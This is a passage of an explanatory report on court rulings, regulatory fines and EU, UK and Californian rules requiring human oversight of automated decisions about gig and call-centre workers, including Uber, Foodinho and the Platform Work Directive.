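### Uber, Ola and the Italian delivery platforms

Drivers have used these rights in court. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how six Uber drivers asked for their data and for an explanation of how the company's systems matched them to passengers, set prices and handled ratings. Ola drivers brought a similar case. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. It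 ruled that these included some decisions short of dismissal, such as Ola's scoring of how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

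That standard is demanding by the norms of most workplaces. Many of the British call-centre managers who review scores would struggle to meet it, since they seemed to have little understanding of how the software produced the scores. The court also put the burden of proof on the company, which held the records. But the case involved people who had lost access to their work, and a court might expect much less of an employer that had only shown someone a message.

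In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine, €825 million, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's systems had suspended drivers flagged for possibly taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. The regulator also found that software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings.

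Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions were usually brief. It has appealed the fine, which it considers disproportionate partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Three earlier Dutch fines against the company also remain unresolved, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

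In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its riders using customer feedback and their delivery records, and riders with better scores got earlier access to shifts. The Garante found that the company hadn't properly explained the system, hadn't ensured that its results were accurate and fair, and gave riders no adequate way to obtain human intervention or contest a result. A few weeks later it fined Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million, partly for a lack of transparency about the algorithms that assigned orders and shifts.

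The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery and the company's system sent a message deactivating his account. In 2024 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Foodinho was still making automated decisions about riders without the required safeguards and had tracked their location outside working hours. It ordered changes, including to the messages riders receive when they lose access. The need for a second investigation suggests that the first fine didn't fix Foodinho's oversight.

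In an earlier Italian case, decided under different law, a Bologna court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's scoring system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fault was that the software treated all absences alike. It recorded them correctly, so an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong.

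### Stronger oversight rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but it covers only work organised through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- **Evaluation:** at least every two years, the platform must assess how individual automated decisions affect people, together with workers' representatives.
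- **Staff:** it needs enough people with the competence and authority to override automated decisions.
- **Protection:** it may not dismiss those people or otherwise treat them badly for doing this work.
- **Repair:** if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of rights, the platform must fix the system or stop using it.
- **Human decisions:** only a person may restrict, suspend or close an account, or take a decision that does equivalent harm.
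- **Review:** workers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions. If they request a review of a serious one, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

The protection for staff addresses a problem that Amazon managers in Poland described: one of them lost the support of human resources after siding with workers too often. Legal protection may not be enough, though, because an employer can pass over a reviewer it finds difficult for promotion without giving a reason.

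The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This ban goes further than the AI Act because it isn't limited to AI or to biometric data. Another provision forbids using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. A courier could cite it against repeated messages telling him to hurry, even if every message was accurate and none led to a suspension. National authorities and courts will decide how much pressure is "undue".

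EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Lithuania had become the fourth country to comply by the deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

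Germany's labour ministry said that the government was still coordinating its position and would publish a draft soon, according to onvista's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). Workers generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so couriers in Germany have to wait for a national law, which Italy already has.

The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive protecting whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are delaying in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules, as employers' groups have requested.

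### The Quality Jobs Act

Workers outside the platform economy may get similar protection from the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission had promised to propose by the end of 2026. It hadn't published the proposal by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters to present their demands, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* reports that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, hoped the proposal would come out early that month.

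There is therefore no text on human oversight to assess, only the plans on which the Commission consulted employers and unions until 28 September. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that these included rules to make automated decisions transparent, put them under human supervision and prevent excessive surveillance. The European Trade Union Confederation also wants workers to help assess the effects of these systems and to have a right to human review of significant automated decisions.

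The phrase "supervision of automated decisions" could exclude prompts. If the agent is free to ignore a message, her employer will say that it has not automated any decision. The wording of that phrase may therefore matter more to her than the rest of the chapter. Even a strong proposal would need the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, and if it were a directive, each country would then have to put it into national law. It took two years from adoption for four countries to do this with the platform rules.

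### Britain and California

The call-centre researchers explain in Social Europe that Britain has no law specifically about AI and relies on existing regulators to apply general principles in their own sectors. They want the law to require meaningful human oversight. Data protection law provides part of such a requirement, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22. Employers may now use software alone to make more kinds of significant decision, provided that they tell the person affected, let them respond, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so token approval by a person still doesn't count as involvement. Like Article 22, these rules apply only to significant decisions, and a prompt about pace is seldom one.

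California's 2026 law targets firings decided by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, partly because it would have required businesses to give notice when using even innocuous tools. Adams-Prassl also cites Californian employment law as barring employment decisions by automated systems that draw on emotion recognition. A rule about firing is easier to understand and enforce than one about every message on a screen, and it gives a worker a clear complaint if nobody looked at her case. But an employer could comply by having a manager read the worker's file, which might consist largely of prompts the worker was right to ignore.

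### Errors that build up before the decision

Rules about final decisions do not cover most prompts. Suppose software that has trouble understanding an agent's accent sends her 40 wrong prompts a month. She closes them, her score falls, and she gets worse shifts. After six months, a manager with full authority reads her file, listens to her and fires her. The employer may have met every requirement for human involvement in the dismissal, even though nobody reviewed any of the 240 wrong prompts.

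Human review works best when the evidence is fresh. If a rule requires review only when a worker is fired, much of the evidence will be old by then. Six months after a prompt, the employer may have deleted the recordings a reviewer would check, and the agent may not remember why she dismissed it.

Some law applies before anyone acts on the agent's score. The AI Act's high-risk category includes monitoring and evaluation, so it can cover the score itself. The Garante intervened over scores and access to shifts. EU health and safety law already requires employers to assess risks to workers, which should include excessive pressure from software, whether or not it uses AI. Social Europe's commentary points out that an employer can comply fully with data protection law while imposing unreasonable targets.

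### The enforcement record

The cases against Uber, Ola, Foodinho and Deliveroo show that regulators and courts can detect and penalise a lack of oversight. All of them concern platforms, where software controls access to paid work and a bad decision causes a clear loss. Most concern suspensions, shifts or pay, and none tested an ordinary employer's advisory prompts.

The closest case is from France, where the data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023, partly over indicators that tracked how quickly each worker scanned items and how long the scanner sat idle. One indicator flagged an error if a worker scanned a second item within 1.25 seconds of the first. The CNIL objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every short break. Its ruling was about surveillance, and it didn't measure how often the flags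 were wrong or whether managers corrected them.

Enforcement is also slow. The Uber fine began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The decision came six years later, and the appeal could take years more. By the time any such case ends, an agent with a faulty pace prompt will probably have changed jobs and the vendor replaced the software.

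Proactive checks could catch problems sooner, but their results depend on how thorough the inspectors are. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits. When the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in 2025, city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one likely breach. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. This example concerns hiring tools rather than prompts to employees, but checking whether a supervisor catches wrong prompts is far harder than checking whether a company has published an audit.

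Workers may also lose some of their ability to gather evidence. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that could let employers resist a worker's request for data if it is made for a purpose other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the proposals to four past cases. They conclude that the Uber and Ola drivers would have found it harder to obtain information and that Uber could have defended its automation more easily. The study was done for a trade union institute, and its conclusions depend on predictions about how courts would read the new wording. The Commission presents the changes as simplification and estimates that the wider package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

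Nobody has yet tested whether the new oversight duties reduce errors. The AI Act's duties haven't begun, and most countries have no law implementing the platform directive. In two or three years, researchers could check whether reviewers overturn more wrong suspensions in countries that adopted the directive on time than in those that were late. An inspector could also ask any employer for the results of a test that plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Without such results, compliance will mostly mean having the required people and documents.

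### How strict should the duties be?

Many prompts do very little harm, and regulating them all would be expensive. Assessing 400 reminders at two hours each would take one person 20 weeks, much of it spent on messages about meetings and empty form fields. Staff might then have less time to examine the few prompts that could hurt someone, and employers might switch off useful reminders to avoid the paperwork. Workers can also absorb only so many notices about software, so Adams-Prassl warns against overloading them with information even as he argues for more disclosure.

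Adams-Prassl argues that human intervention can be counterproductive and that rules for particular situations should replace broad bans on automated decisions. He would ban some automated decisions outright, such as dismissals, and elsewhere use safeguards such as involving people in the design of a system, letting them challenge individual results, and regularly reviewing the system as a whole. For prompts that appear thousands of times a day, regularly reviewing the whole system is much more realistic than approving each message.

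Those who want stricter duties can reply that nobody can judge the stakes of a prompt from its wording. "Try slowing down" is trivial unless it affects pay, and workers often can't tell whether it does. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) cites a Eurobarometer in which 62 per cent of respondents knew that their employer used digital tools to manage work, but only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation. When software does make decisions, its mistakes can harm workers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

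Both sides have a point, and the law could accommodate them by basing duties on how the records of prompts are used and what harm an error could cause. A reminder system that keeps no records on individuals and doesn't affect safety would need little more than a named person responsible for it and a way to report faults. Stricter duties would apply when managers can use the log to judge someone, or when a wrong or missing prompt could injure a patient or a driver. These would include regular checks of both the prompts and the cases where none appeared, and a right to have the record corrected before anyone relies on it.

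Deciding when managers "can use" a log is difficult. If the duties began only once managers actually used it, an employer could promise not to look and change its mind later. German co-determination avoids this by covering any system capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends, but it therefore also covers a lot of harmless software. An employer that wanted the lighter rules could instead delete the names from its log, which an inspector can verify far more easily than a promise.
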